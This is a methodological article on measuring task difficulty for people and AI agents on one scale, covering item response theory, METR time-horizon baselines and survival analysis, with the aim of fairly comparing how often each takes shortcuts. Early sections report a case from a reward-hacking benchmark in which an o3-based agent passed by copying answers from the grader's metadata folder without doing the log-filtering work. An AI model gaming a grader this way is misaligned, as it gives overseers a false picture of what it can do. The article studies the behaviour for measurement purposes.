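# Placing human workers and AI agents on a common task-difficulty scale

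## What it means for a task to be equally hard for a person and an agent

Researchers often test AI systems on the same tasks they give people, such as fixing a bug, searching a log, or training a small statistical model. A program or a reviewer then scores the result. Some people and agents get a passing score without doing the work, for instance by copying an answer that the test's designers left within reach. It is difficult to compare how readily the two groups do this, because both may take such shortcuts more often on work they find hard, and the tasks they get are seldom equally hard for both. Psychometrics, the study of how to measure abilities with tests, has long placed test-takers and questions on one scale, and researchers have begun to apply its methods to AI systems.

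A made-up case shows how far off a naive comparison can be. Tasks come in two kinds, easy and hard. People take a shortcut on 2% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and agents do exactly the same. But 80% of the people's work is easy, against 20% of the agents' work. The overall rates are then:

- people: 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%
- agents: 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 20% = 16.4%

An auditor who sees only the totals will report that agents take shortcuts about three times as often as people, but the totals would swap if each group did the other's work. Totals can also hide a real difference in behaviour. If agents took shortcuts on only 1% of easy tasks and 6.75% of hard ones, their total would be 5.6%, the same as people's.

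Comparing people and agents within each kind of task solves the problem if "easy" means the same thing for both. If a manager sorts the tasks by asking the firm's engineers, "easy" means easy for engineers, and an agent may fail some of those tasks nine times in ten.

### Workers, shortcuts and honest attempts

A *worker* is any person or agent that attempts the task. An *agent* is a language model together with its *scaffold* (the software that gives it tools), its settings, and its budget of time or tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Because a model's ability may change in a better scaffold, Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, count each pairing of model and scaffold as a separate agent. Their data contain 497 agents, made from 216 models and 90 scaffolds.

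A *shortcut* is a way of getting a passing score that the task's rules or evident purpose exclude. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), a suite of tasks built to catch agents taking shortcuts, describes a run in which an agent based on OpenAI's o3 model had to extract certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte service log. Filtering the log takes about eight tool calls. The agent instead listed the files in the task folder, found the identifiers in the grader's metadata, and copied them, using two calls. People take shortcuts too. To prevent cheating in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a study from the Berkeley non-profit METR, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) recorded the screens of the professionals they hired, and they discarded attempts in which someone had used a forbidden AI tool.

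The o3 agent copied a correct answer, so a pass does not show how the worker reached the answer. Thaman therefore scores correctness and shortcuts separately. An *honest attempt* is one in which either no shortcut was available or checks found no sign that the worker took one. Removing shortcuts gives a stronger guarantee than checking for them because, as Thaman concedes, the logs may miss some exploits. The reported exploit rates are therefore lower bounds.

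The *honest success probability* is the chance that a given worker solves a given task without a shortcut, under stated conditions of time, tools and help. Counting shortcuts as successes would be circular, because the shortcuts would then affect the difficulty rating used to study them. Suppose an agent can honestly solve a task 30% of the time, and takes a working shortcut in a quarter of the attempts that it would otherwise fail. Its pass rate is 47.5%. A researcher who judges difficulty by that pass rate will record the shortcuts as happening on a moderately hard task, when the task was actually hard for the agent. Krsteski and Meyer warn more generally that a task may look easy because it is familiar or open to shortcuts.

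### From difficulty to probability

Percentages are awkward units for difficulty because they are compressed near 0% and 100%. Statisticians instead use the *logit*, the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1−p)). A probability of 50% is 0 logits, 73% is 1, 88% is 2 and 95% is about 3. The scale has no upper limit, and each one-logit increase multiplies the odds by the same factor, about 2.7.

*Item response theory* (IRT) is a family of statistical models that put workers and tasks on this scale together. Each worker has an *ability*, θ, and each task a *difficulty*, b. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance of success depends only on the gap between them:

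$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,b-\theta}}$$

The gap b − θ is the task's *relative difficulty* for that worker. Plotted against it, the probability falls along an S-shaped curve that passes through these points:

| b − θ (logits) | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of honest success | 95% | 88% | 73% | 50% | 27% | 12% | 5% |

A person with θ = 1 has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task with b = 1. An agent with θ = −0.5 has only an 18% chance, because the task's relative difficulty for the agent is b − θ = 1.5. To see how the agent behaves when its chance is also 50%, a researcher would need a different task, with b = −0.5. The same task can therefore be harder for one worker than for another, and the tasks that would make their work equally hard can have nothing else in common.

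The formula uses θ and b only through their difference, so adding 5 to every θ and every b changes no probability, and the zero of the scale is a convention. Krsteski and Meyer set zero at the average ability of their agents. This causes no problem within one study, but if someone fits one model to people and another to agents, each with its own zero, a b of 1 in one is not comparable to a b of 1 in the other. The two scales need something in common, such as *anchor tasks*, which both people and agents attempt.

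Krsteski and Meyer point out that b summarises *apparent* difficulty, so it can reflect anything that makes workers fail or pass. A task can have a high b because the scorer is too strict or because nobody could complete it in the environment provided, and a low b because the models were already trained on the problem.

### The conditions are part of the difficulty

Both θ and b depend on the circumstances of the attempt. The clearest evidence comes from a small experiment in which Kwa and colleagues had maintainers and outside contractors fix the same real issues from an internal code repository. On one issue, the maintainer took 5 minutes and the contractor 81, and both earned full marks. On another, the maintainer earned full marks in 20 minutes, while the contractor spent 113 minutes on a fix that reviewers would not have merged without changes. Across the issues that both groups attempted,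 contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long.

The contractors were skilled but lacked *context*, which Kwa and colleagues define as information that experienced employees use and that neither the task description nor most outside experts can supply. Here it includes which bugs the package has had before, where things are in the code, and what the organisation cares about. With a one-hour time limit, the maintainer's chance of finishing the 5-minute issue would hardly change, but the contractor would still be 21 minutes from finishing and would fail. Asking how hard the issue is "for a person" therefore makes little sense without saying which person and how long they have.

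Pay also affects how difficult a task appears to be for people. Kwa and colleagues paid their contractors for up to 8 hours per task, yet the contractors' success rate dropped to one half on tasks of about 1.5 hours. The researchers think that figure is artificially low because the pay scheme made it profitable to guess quickly or give up and move on. If so, the figure reflects patience under that contract as much as skill. This is a particular problem for a study of shortcuts, since a bonus that makes people quit early may well make them cheat early too.

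Tasks are also harder for an agent when its token budget is small. Every model for which Kwa and colleagues had cost data did better with a larger one, though most levelled off far below the maximum budget.

Identical conditions can affect people and agents differently. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that the people METR times generally get the same instructions and affordances as the agents, and that both have much less context than a professional doing such work in an ordinary job. But in a January note on the limits of its own measurements, METR (2026) observes that agents are usually much faster than people on the tasks they solve. A two-hour limit might therefore stop half the people and none of the agents. It seems better to state the conditions for each worker and treat them as part of the honest success probability than to rely on identical rules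 to make a task equally hard.

### Equal chance and equal effort

So far "equally hard" has meant an equal chance of honest success. In ordinary speech it can also mean that a task takes equal effort or time, and the two meanings can give different answers for long routine work. Suppose a careful clerk and an agent each have to copy the date and total from 800 scanned invoices into a spreadsheet, and each has a 95% chance of getting the whole job right. The clerk needs two days and the agent needs ten minutes. The relative difficulty is about −3 logits for both, so the job is equally easy for them by the standard of equal chance, but almost anyone who had spent two days on it would say it was harder for the clerk.

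In the opposite case, two tasks take the same time but people are not equally likely to succeed at them. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan compared multiplying 67 by 34 by hand with solving a separable differential equation. Both take about the same time for people who can do them, but far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein, a METR researcher, replied that METR wants to factor out expertise and measure something closer to the number of actions a task requires, though he admitted that this is hard to define precisely.

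METR's yardstick thus measures effort on the human side and chance on the agent's side: it asks how long the tasks take people that an agent solves half the time. That works as long as human effort and the agent's chance move together, and sometimes they don't. Among the repository issues, the simplest for the maintainers was to write comments across ten Python files, which took them under five minutes. Agents built on models from 2024 failed it in all 30 runs. Newer agents may well manage it, but nobody could have guessed the failure from the five minutes. (A contractor needed about an hour and a half, which would have been a better warning.)

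One argument for defining equal difficulty as an equal chance of passing honestly, in a study of shortcuts, is that this chance determines how much a worker can gain from a shortcut. If a shortcut guarantees a pass, it raises the chance of passing by 5 percentage points for a worker with a 95% honest chance and by 90 points for a worker with a 10% honest chance. Two workers with the same honest chance therefore have the same amount to gain, whether they are people or agents. Krsteski and Meyer cite earlier work along these lines, in which people turn to dishonesty when tasks grow complex and agents exploit loopholes near the limit of their competence.

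However, some shortcuts have little to do with the chance of failing. When Thaman removed the metadata folder from the log task, the same agent solved it honestly, so it was able to do the work. The shortcut had saved it about six tool calls. In a reasoning trace that Thaman quotes as typical, the agent argues that looking in such a folder first would be far more efficient than scanning the logs. Thaman notes that such traces do not always reflect what drove the choice, but the explanation fits the behaviour. The clerk with the invoices would have a similar but stronger motive.

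Existing data do not show which motive matters more. Agents took more shortcuts on Thaman's harder task variants, which raise the median number of tool calls in an honest solution from 12 to 23, tighten budgets, and add hidden checks. These changes increase effort and presumably lower the chance of success, so either could explain the extra shortcuts.

Equal chance of success is still the better basis for matching, mostly because people and agents share no unit of effort. Kwa and colleagues converted hours and tokens into dollars and found that more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would. But dollars don't measure the worker's effort, since the agent doesn't pay for its own tokens, while a clerk given a two-day task has to work both days. A sound design matches workers on b − θ, the task's difficulty minus the worker's ability. It also records workload,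 in hours for people and in tool calls or tokens for agents, so that an analyst can check whether results differ between long routine tasks and short risky ones.

### Three sources of evidence

Researchers cannot observe b − θ directly, so they infer it from how long people take, how often a worker succeeds, or a statistical model of many workers on many tasks.

Kwa and colleagues set a task's difficulty equal to the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it, and estimated only the agents' abilities. In a March note on modelling choices, METR (2026) lists, among the ideas not yet explored thoroughly, letting difficulty for agents differ from human time. Two Berkeley statisticians, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), have since tried this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They found that difficulty for agents rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except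 between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely rises.

Success rates are a closer measure of difficulty. We can estimate an agent's chance of success by having it attempt the same task many times from a clean start. A person who has solved the task once can't start fresh, so we have to estimate their chance from the results of similar people.

Item response models need only a table of who solved which tasks, and the table can have gaps. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) uses the same Rasch formula for students and language models. It also warns that the formula's main attraction, that a task's difficulty does not depend on who attempts it, is not guaranteed. This property fails under *differential item functioning* (DIF), when a task is harder for members of one group than for members of another with the same estimated ability.

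| Evidence | What researchers observe | What they must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Completion times | How long skilled people take when they succeed | Work that takes people longer is harder for agents, by a known amount; the people timed have the right skill and context |
| Honest success rates | Passes and failures in separate attempts under fixed conditions | The checks catch shortcuts; repeated attempts are informative; similar people can stand in for one person's repeats |
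| Item response models | A table of successes and failures for many workers and tasks | One ability per worker is enough; anchor tasks keep the same difficulty for people and agents |

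## Timing people on the tasks

A *human baseline* is a timed, scored attempt at a task by a person with relevant skills, used to measure how long the task takes or how hard it is. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 baselines, totaling 2,529 hours. They had to make many decisions about method to support a claim like "this task takes a person four hours".

The tasks came from three collections. SWAA has 66 single-step tasks that take a person seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. HCAST has 97 software tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench has seven machine learning research tasks, each rated at eight hours. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts on SWAA, but in only 286 of 558 on HCAST and RE-Bench combined. An appendix gives the same 286 successes out of about 460 attempts for HCAST alone, which would make the success rate 62% instead of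 51%. On either count, a large share of the attempts by skilled, paid professionals produced no usable time, so the time estimates depend heavily on how a researcher treats those attempts.

### Running the attempts

METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years of relevant experience on average. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same software environment as the agents. Better engineers would have been faster, and METR gives the staff of AI laboratories as an example in its January note. Average engineers would presumably have been slower.

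METR timed people in two ways. On HCAST, each person worked towards a target score, and METR measured how long it took. On RE-Bench, each person had eight hours to get the best score they could, and the average score of those who spent between seven and nine hours became the pass mark. The RE-Bench method produces no completion time, so METR rates every task at eight hours. It also nearly fixes the human success rate in advance, since roughly half of any group will fall below its own average. A RE-Bench task therefore has a relative difficulty near 0 logits for the people who set its pass mark, however hard the work is.

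METR also forbade AI tools on HCAST but allowed them on RE-Bench, and Kwa and colleagues warn that this may have raised the human scores on RE-Bench. A study that compares people to AI agents shouldn't mix baselines from people who used AI tools with baselines from people who didn't.

On short tasks, much of the measured time is overhead. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit. This overhead may partly explain why Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for agents hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. METR's usual setup adds seconds or tens of seconds to every attempt, which would have been too much to time the SWAA tasks accurately. METR's own staff therefore did those tasks in a purpose-built web app, which started the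 clock after the general instructions and stopped it when the person chose an answer.

Someone also has to decide what counts as success. A program scored all the tasks in the three collections, but METR had to choose a success threshold for those with a continuous score. A higher threshold would have meant longer times and more failures. Scoring by hand is less reliable. When Kwa and colleagues had people grade fixes to a code repository, the maintainers' scores correlated with one another at 88–91%, and the contractors' at 50–60%. With graders like the contractors, whether a baseline counted as a success could depend on who graded it.

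### Outsiders and insiders

The largest effect in the study came from what people already knew about the code. The 5- to 18-fold gap between contractors and maintainers in the repository experiment rests on only four issues, and it looks different if one subtracts the times instead of dividing them:

| Issue | Maintainer (min) | Contractor (min) | Ratio | Extra minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create a missing output folder | 5 | 81 | 16 | 76 |
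| Second half of a two-part issue | 5 | 69 | 14 | 64 |
| Write comments in ten files | 5 | 93 | 19 | 88 |
| Reweight runs in a statistical routine | 20 | 113 | 6 | 93 |

The ratio varies by a factor of three, while the extra time stays between about one hour and an hour and a half. This looks more like a fixed amount of time spent getting to know the repository than like contractors working more slowly throughout. Contractors often had to find out what a tool was, or remind themselves what a statistical term meant. Four issues are too few to be sure, especially as one contractor worked on a slightly different version of the task and another produced a fix that wasn't ready to merge.

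A second small experiment gave a similar result. SWE-bench Verified is a collection of real software issues that annotators sorted by how long a fix would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code. Kwa and colleagues gave four issues labelled "under 15 minutes" to their own contractors, who lacked that context and took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two issues labelled "1 to 4 hours" took between two and three hours each, within the labelled range. Lack of context slowed the contractors greatly on the short issues but hardly at all on the long ones.

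METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task in its collection as taking two hours for a new hire or a freelance contractor, rather than for someone who knows the project. That seems the right reference point for judging agents, since they also start without the project's history, and in the repository experiment the contractors' times predicted the agents' success better than the maintainers' did. It does not suit a study of employees working on their own firm's code, because contractors' times would make short tasks look far harder than they are for those employees. An auditor could then compare employees who found the work easy with agents that struggled, and attribute the difference in shortcuts to character rather than difficulty.

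### Pay and permission to quit

METR paid its contractors by the hour, with bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other people. It also encouraged them to drop tasks they seemed unlikely to finish in a reasonable time. This was a sensible way to collect successful attempts cheaply, but it makes the data a poor measure of how often people succeed.

The contractors' time horizon, the task length at which they solved half of the tasks, was only about 1.5 hours. Kwa and colleagues point out that someone paid for up to eight hours might be expected to have a horizon of about eight hours. They distrust the lower figure partly because the pay scheme rewarded quick guesses. They also note that some contractors lacked the expertise for their task, and that others stopped for no clear reason, perhaps because of an interruption or boredom, even on work that seemed within their ability.

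A flat hourly rate would remove the reason to quit early, but also the reason to hurry, so recorded times would probably lengthen. Since every pay scheme affects how people work, the practical choice is to pay baseliners the same way as the people whose shortcuts the study will examine.

Pay can also distort times in the other direction. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, the writer of one task describes recruiting a tester to try it. Nobody completed a successful baseline of that task, so METR's estimate relied mainly on the hours the tester reported. Both the writer and the tester earned more if that number was higher. The writer says both were honest but is uneasy about the incentive. METR's data list the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

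### One number from several attempts

To get a single time for each task, Kwa and colleagues take the *geometric mean* of the successful attempts, which means multiplying the n completion times together and taking the nth root. If two people finish in 2 hours and 8 hours, the geometric mean is 4 hours and the ordinary average is 5. They prefer the geometric mean because it predicts agents' success better. It does so because human times are roughly *lognormal*, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. A few people take very long and pull an ordinary average upwards, while the geometric mean stays near the *median*, the time within which half of people finish. In its January note, METR says that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher.

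In the 2025 study, 21 HCAST tasks had no baseline, so researchers estimated their length from informal test runs and from similar tasks with known times. In its March note, METR reckons that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of 4 of a task's true length, compared with about a factor of 3 for 80% of single baselines.

The share of long tasks whose human time is estimated rather than measured has since grown. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the collection from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and dropping 15. It also revised 53 tasks, changing the human time for 26 of them. The dropped and revised tasks generally had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or easy shortcuts. The number of tasks rated at eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but the number of those with a measured human time fell from six to five. Researchers estimated the human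 time for the other 26.

In November, METR published a further capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds more open-ended tasks and others estimated to take people far longer than those in the original collection, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Measured baselines will be even scarcer for tasks this long, because hiring a professional for a week is expensive and they may fail the task.

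Using estimated times has little effect on METR's main result, the speed at which agents improve. The HCAST contributor repeated the 2025 analysis without the estimated tasks and got almost the same trend. But a trend over many tasks can stay nearly the same despite large errors in individual ones, while a study that matches a person's task with an agent's needs accurate individual ratings. The contributor's own task would be a bad choice for such a match, since its easy version is rated as taking longer.

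### What the failures say about the task

Averaging only the times of successful attempts makes hard tasks look easier than they are. The HCAST contributor illustrates this with two tasks, one that takes people between 1 and 10 hours and another that takes between 1 and 100 hours, with every time in each range equally likely. If everyone has to stop at eight hours, the successful times for both tasks will be spread evenly between 1 and 8 hours, so the tasks will get the same rating. The results differ only in how many people finish, which is 78% for the first task and 7% for the second.

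Statisticians handle this problem with *survival analysis*, which medical researchers developed for trials that end while some patients are still alive. The researchers know only that these patients lived at least until the end of the trial, so their survival times are called *censored*. In the same way, a person still working when the clock stops at eight hours has a censored completion time of "more than 8 hours".

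Suppose four people attempt a task. Three finish, in 2.5, 4 and 6.4 hours, and the fourth is still working at eight hours. The geometric mean of the successes is exactly 4 hours. To include the fourth person, assume that times are lognormal around an unknown median m, with a standard deviation of 0.78 on the log scale (the value that METR estimates for its baseliners). Then find the m that makes all four observations most likely together:

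$$L(m)=\prod_{i=1}^{3}\varphi\!\left(\frac{\ln t_i-\ln m}{0.78}\right)\times\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln 8-\ln m}{0.78}\right)\right]$$

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area to the left of that point. The product covers the three people who finished, and the bracketed term is the chance that someone needs more than eight hours. If m were 4 hours, that chance would be only 19%. Raising m makes the unfinished attempt more likely but fits the three finishing times less well, and the best compromise is about 5.4 hours. The one unfinished attempt raises the estimate by 35%. If a second person were also still working at eight hours, the estimate would be about 6.6 hours.

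The true correction may be larger, because METR estimated the 0.78 from successful attempts alone, and cutting off the slow attempts makes times look less spread out than they are.

METR has not done this for its own ratings. Kwa and colleagues say they would need many more baselines to work out how success depends on time for each task. They add that people often failed for reasons that wouldn't apply to an AI model, such as boredom or a lack of the right expertise. They accept that leaving out the failures biases the ratings downwards, especially for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the baseliners succeeded.

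Their objection has some force, because the method assumes that when a person stops is unrelated to how much longer they would have needed. That holds for an eight-hour limit that applies to everyone, and probably for someone who has to leave because of a phone call, but not for a contractor who stops after 40 minutes because they see that the task is hopeless. Recording that attempt as "more than 40 minutes" discards most of what the contractor learned. Someone who submits a wrong answer after two hours is even harder to classify, since they thought they had finished. A person without the necessary skill might never finish, but the lognormal curve assumes that everyone eventually does.

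*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of METR's data, tests how much the choice matters. Taking account of failed attempts raises agents' time horizons by 28% to 47%, but it changes the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's choice therefore has little effect on the trend, which is METR's main interest. ErnestScribbler cautions that the trend could also be off if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, and that nobody outside METR has the data to check.

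The case for keeping failed attempts is stronger when a study compares shortcut rates. METR times people to rate tasks for agents, so it can reasonably ignore a contractor's boredom. A study of shortcuts also needs the person's own chance of success, and a person who gets bored and gives up has failed. People who give up may also be the most likely to cheat when they can. A researcher should therefore keep every attempt and record when and why it ended, separating those that ran out of time from those in which the person quit or submitted something wrong. The same applies to attempts in which someone used a forbidden tool. These don't show how long the task takes under the rules, but if people cheat mostly when they are stuck, deleting them leaves a sample of people who found the task unusually easy.

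### From a typical time to a chance of finishing

With a median time and a spread, one can work out how likely a person is to finish within a given limit. If times are lognormal with median m and a log standard deviation of 0.78, the chance of finishing within L hours is

$$P(T\le L)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(L/m)}{0.78}\right)$$

For a task that typically takes 4 hours and a limit of 8, L/m is 2. Its logarithm is 0.693, and dividing by 0.78 gives 0.89. The area under the bell curve to the left of 0.89 is 81%. Only the ratio of the limit to the typical time matters, so one short table covers every task:

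| Limit ÷ typical time | ¼ | ½ | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of finishing in time | 4% | 19% | 50% | 81% | 96% |
| Relative difficulty (logits) | +3.2 | +1.5 | 0 | −1.5 | −3.2 |

The bottom row is the chance converted to the common scale, with the sign reversed so that higher means harder. Cutting the time limit from eight hours to four raises the difficulty of a 4-hour task from −1.5 logits to 0.

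These chances apply to a person drawn at random from the pool. The 0.78 includes both lasting differences between people and day-to-day luck, which can't be separated with only one attempt per person. Suppose each accounts for half of the variance. Someone whose usual speed is one standard deviation better than average would then finish the 4-hour task within eight hours 99% of the time, and someone equally far below average would do so only 60% of the time, so the overall figure of 81% would be a poor estimate for either of them.

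The formula also leaves out failures that more time would not fix, which seem to have been very common in METR's data. For a task that typically takes 1.5 hours, the formula gives a 98% chance of finishing within eight hours. METR's contractors, who had up to eight paid hours, succeeded at such tasks about half the time. Almost all of those failures must have had a cause other than lack of time, such as a wrong answer, a missing skill or a decision to give up. A simple correction is to multiply the formula's result by the share of people who would succeed with unlimited time. If that share is one half, the chance on the 4-hour task falls from 81% to 41%.

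Another calculation gives a similar figure. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an online essay that reuses METR's baseline data, puts the contractors' success rate at about 22% on 16-hour tasks. A straight line in logits between that point and 50% at 1.5 hours gives roughly 37% at 4 hours. The same 4-hour task could therefore have a relative difficulty for people of −1.5 logits based on time alone, or about +0.5 if every failure counts. Which estimate is more accurate depends on how many of the contractors would have carried on and succeeded under a different contract.

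The essay uses the success rates to find the task length at which an agent and METR's contractors are equally reliable. For an agent built on GPT-5, a model from August 2025, the two curves cross at about 4.5 hours. The contractors succeeded less often than the agent on shorter tasks and more often on longer ones, although the agent's 50% horizon was only 2.3 hours. A study of shortcuts needs this kind of match, but the doubt about the contract applies here too. If the contractors had persisted and succeeded more often, the curves would have crossed at a shorter task length, and some of the tasks that seemed harder for the contractors would have been harder for the agent.

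## Converting human time into difficulty for an agent

To use human completion times to predict how an agent will perform, a researcher needs a formula that converts a time, such as 30 minutes, into the agent's chance of success. The researcher also needs some evidence that the formula works for the kind of task in question.

### METR's formula

Kwa and colleagues use the same S-shaped curve as the Rasch model, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty:

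$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,\beta(\ln t-\ln h)}}$$

Here t is the task's human time, h is the agent's *time horizon*, and β is a slope that sets how fast success declines as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the exponent is zero and the agent's chance of success is 50%. The task's relative difficulty for the agent, b − θ, is therefore β(ln t − ln h). The value of t comes from the human baselines, and the researchers choose the h and β that best fit the agent's passes and failures.

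An agent with a 2-hour horizon and a slope of 0.86 has a 77% chance of completing a 30-minute task. The task is a quarter of the horizon, and ln ¼ is −1.386, so its relative difficulty is 0.86 × −1.386 = −1.19 logits. An 8-hour task is four times the horizon, so its relative difficulty is +1.19 logits and the chance of success is 23%. Each doubling of human time adds about 0.6 logits. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, a comparison of nine benchmarks, gives roughly the same average slope for METR's own tasks.

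| Human time ÷ horizon | 1/16 | ¼ | ½ | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human time, for a 2-hour horizon | 7.5 min | 30 min | 1 h | 2 h | 4 h | 8 h | 32 h |
| Relative difficulty (logits) | −2.4 | −1.2 | −0.6 | 0 | +0.6 | +1.2 | +2.4 |
| Chance of success | 92% | 77% | 64% | 50% | 36% | 23% | 8% |

The agent's chance of success falls gradually as tasks get longer. It has an 80% chance on tasks about five times shorter than its 50% horizon, or 24 minutes in this example. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in their data, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

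Kwa and colleagues give each agent its own slope, which makes it hard to place tasks on a common scale. If one agent has a slope of 0.5 and another a slope of 1, doubling the human time makes a task 0.35 logits harder for the first and 0.69 logits harder for the second, so the gap in difficulty between two tasks depends on which agent attempts them. Using a single slope for all agents removes this problem. METR tried this in its March note, and Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison on held-out tasks. The shared slope predicted better on 11 of their 12 measures.

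### Checking time against difficulty

The formula assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. One way to test this is to estimate difficulty from agents' results alone and then see how well it lines up with the times. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, did so with results from METR's 170 tasks and four other collections: software issues, machine learning competitions, security puzzles, and office work from 44 occupations. They fitted a *two-parameter* item response model, in which each task has a difficulty b and a *discrimination* a, the rate at which the chance of success changes with ability:

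$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=a(\theta-b)$$

Task difficulty, *b*, was estimated from passes and failures alone, then compared with METR's human times. A linear fit on *b* explained 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time, and each extra unit of difficulty was associated with a 2.26-fold increase in time. Because the discrimination parameter, *a*, differs between tasks, raising *b* by one unit lowers the log-odds of success by *a*, not by exactly 1.

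Liu and colleagues wanted human times for benchmarks that lacked them, so they fitted a line that predicts time from difficulty. Inverting that line to estimate difficulty from a known time gives estimates that are too far from the average, because time and difficulty are imperfectly correlated. With an R² of 0.81, a task that takes people 2.26 times as long is on average about 0.81 units harder, whereas the inverted line would put it one unit harder.

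The wide range of task times, from about one second to 30 hours, also inflates the R² of 0.81, because any reasonable measure would separate choosing a file name from writing GPU code. Suppose the natural logarithms of the times have a standard deviation of 3, which is plausible for a collection split between tasks of a few seconds and around an hour. The standard deviation of the errors is then 3 × √0.19 ≈ 1.3, which corresponds to a factor of 3.7 in time. That is accurate enough to distinguish minutes from days, but a study that treats two tasks as equally hard needs much more precision.

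The line did less well on tasks from outside METR's collection. On the security puzzles, R² fell to 0.45, although 92% of the predicted times were between half and double the recorded ones. Liu and colleagues had left out the puzzles that no model solved, because the difficulty of a task that everyone fails has no clear upper limit. On the software issues, the predicted times increased across the annotators' four time bands.

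Two language models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, also estimated the human times from the task descriptions. Their estimates varied too little across the software issues and were too long for the security puzzles, so they are not a good substitute for timing people.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

A straight line through such a wide range of times can hide a bend. Nguyen and Fithian looked for one in METR's newer collection, using results from 26 agents on 228 tasks. They wrote the difficulty of each task as a sum of three parts:

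$$b_i=f(\log_2 t_i)+\xi_{\text{family}}+\varepsilon_i$$

The function f is a *spline*, a smooth curve made of joined pieces. It can be steep in some places and flat in others, but it never decreases. The second part, ξ, is shared by tasks of the same family, such as crosswords of different sizes, which tend to be unusually easy or hard together. The third part, ε, lets two tasks with the same human time differ in difficulty for reasons specific to each task. The agent's chance of success depends on its ability and the task's difficulty, b, as in the Rasch model.

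A flexible curve always fits the data it was drawn through at least as well as a straight line, so a fair comparison needs new tasks. Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each model to four of them and predicted the results in the fifth, then repeated this until they had predicted every group. One of their measures was the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the prediction and the outcome, where lower is better. A prediction of 80% scores 0.04 if the run succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. They used four such scores, each with three ways of weighting the tasks, and the curve beat the shared-slope straight line in all 12 comparisons. Most of the gain came from agents with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For most individual agents, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

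Their diagnostic plot shows where the two methods disagree. Each point is a task, with its human time on the horizontal axis and its estimated difficulty for agents on the vertical axis, and the curve f runs through the points. A dashed reference line has the slope at which human time would explain half of the variation in difficulty. Human time is a good guide to difficulty where f is at least that steep, as it is over most of the range. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, however, f is nearly flat. An agent whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both horizons grew tenfold.

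For matching tasks, the flat stretch means that METR's formula predicts differences in difficulty that don't exist for agents. With a slope of 0.86, a 25-minute task should be 1.8 logits harder for an agent than a 3-minute task, but on Nguyen and Fithian's curve the two are about equally hard. For a person with a half-hour limit, the 25-minute task is harder.

The bend barely affects estimates of agents' ability, however. Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores, once rescaled, match METR's published time horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), because each agent's score depends on its results across all the tasks, and the flat stretch covers only a small part of them. METR's straight line thus seems to misjudge the difficulty of some tasks but still rate agents correctly. The straight and curved versions hardly differ for the strongest agents, which solve nearly every task that takes humans under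 30 minutes.

For those agents, the doubt is about the longest tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the straight line to continue for tasks longer than those in the present collection, and it may become flatter or steeper again beyond a day. Most of METR's longest tasks have only estimated human times, so a bend in the curve may be hard to distinguish from errors in the estimates.

### Where human time is a poor guide

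METR suggests that human time predicts difficulty for an agent because longer tasks usually have more steps, and the agent may need to get all of them right. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it will complete a 10-step task 90% of the time and a 100-step task 37% of the time. If this explanation is correct, time should predict difficulty less well when longer tasks don't contain more steps that can go wrong.

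Models' accuracy on questions about videos falls slowly as the videos get longer. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under 2 minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate, its accuracy would reach 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. METR suspected that long videos were mostly padding, so it tested GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions for which annotators had marked the relevant segments of the video. Doubling the length of those segments lowered accuracy by about 0.9 percentage points, and the true effect could have been zero. METR attributes this to questions having about the same number of steps however long the video is.

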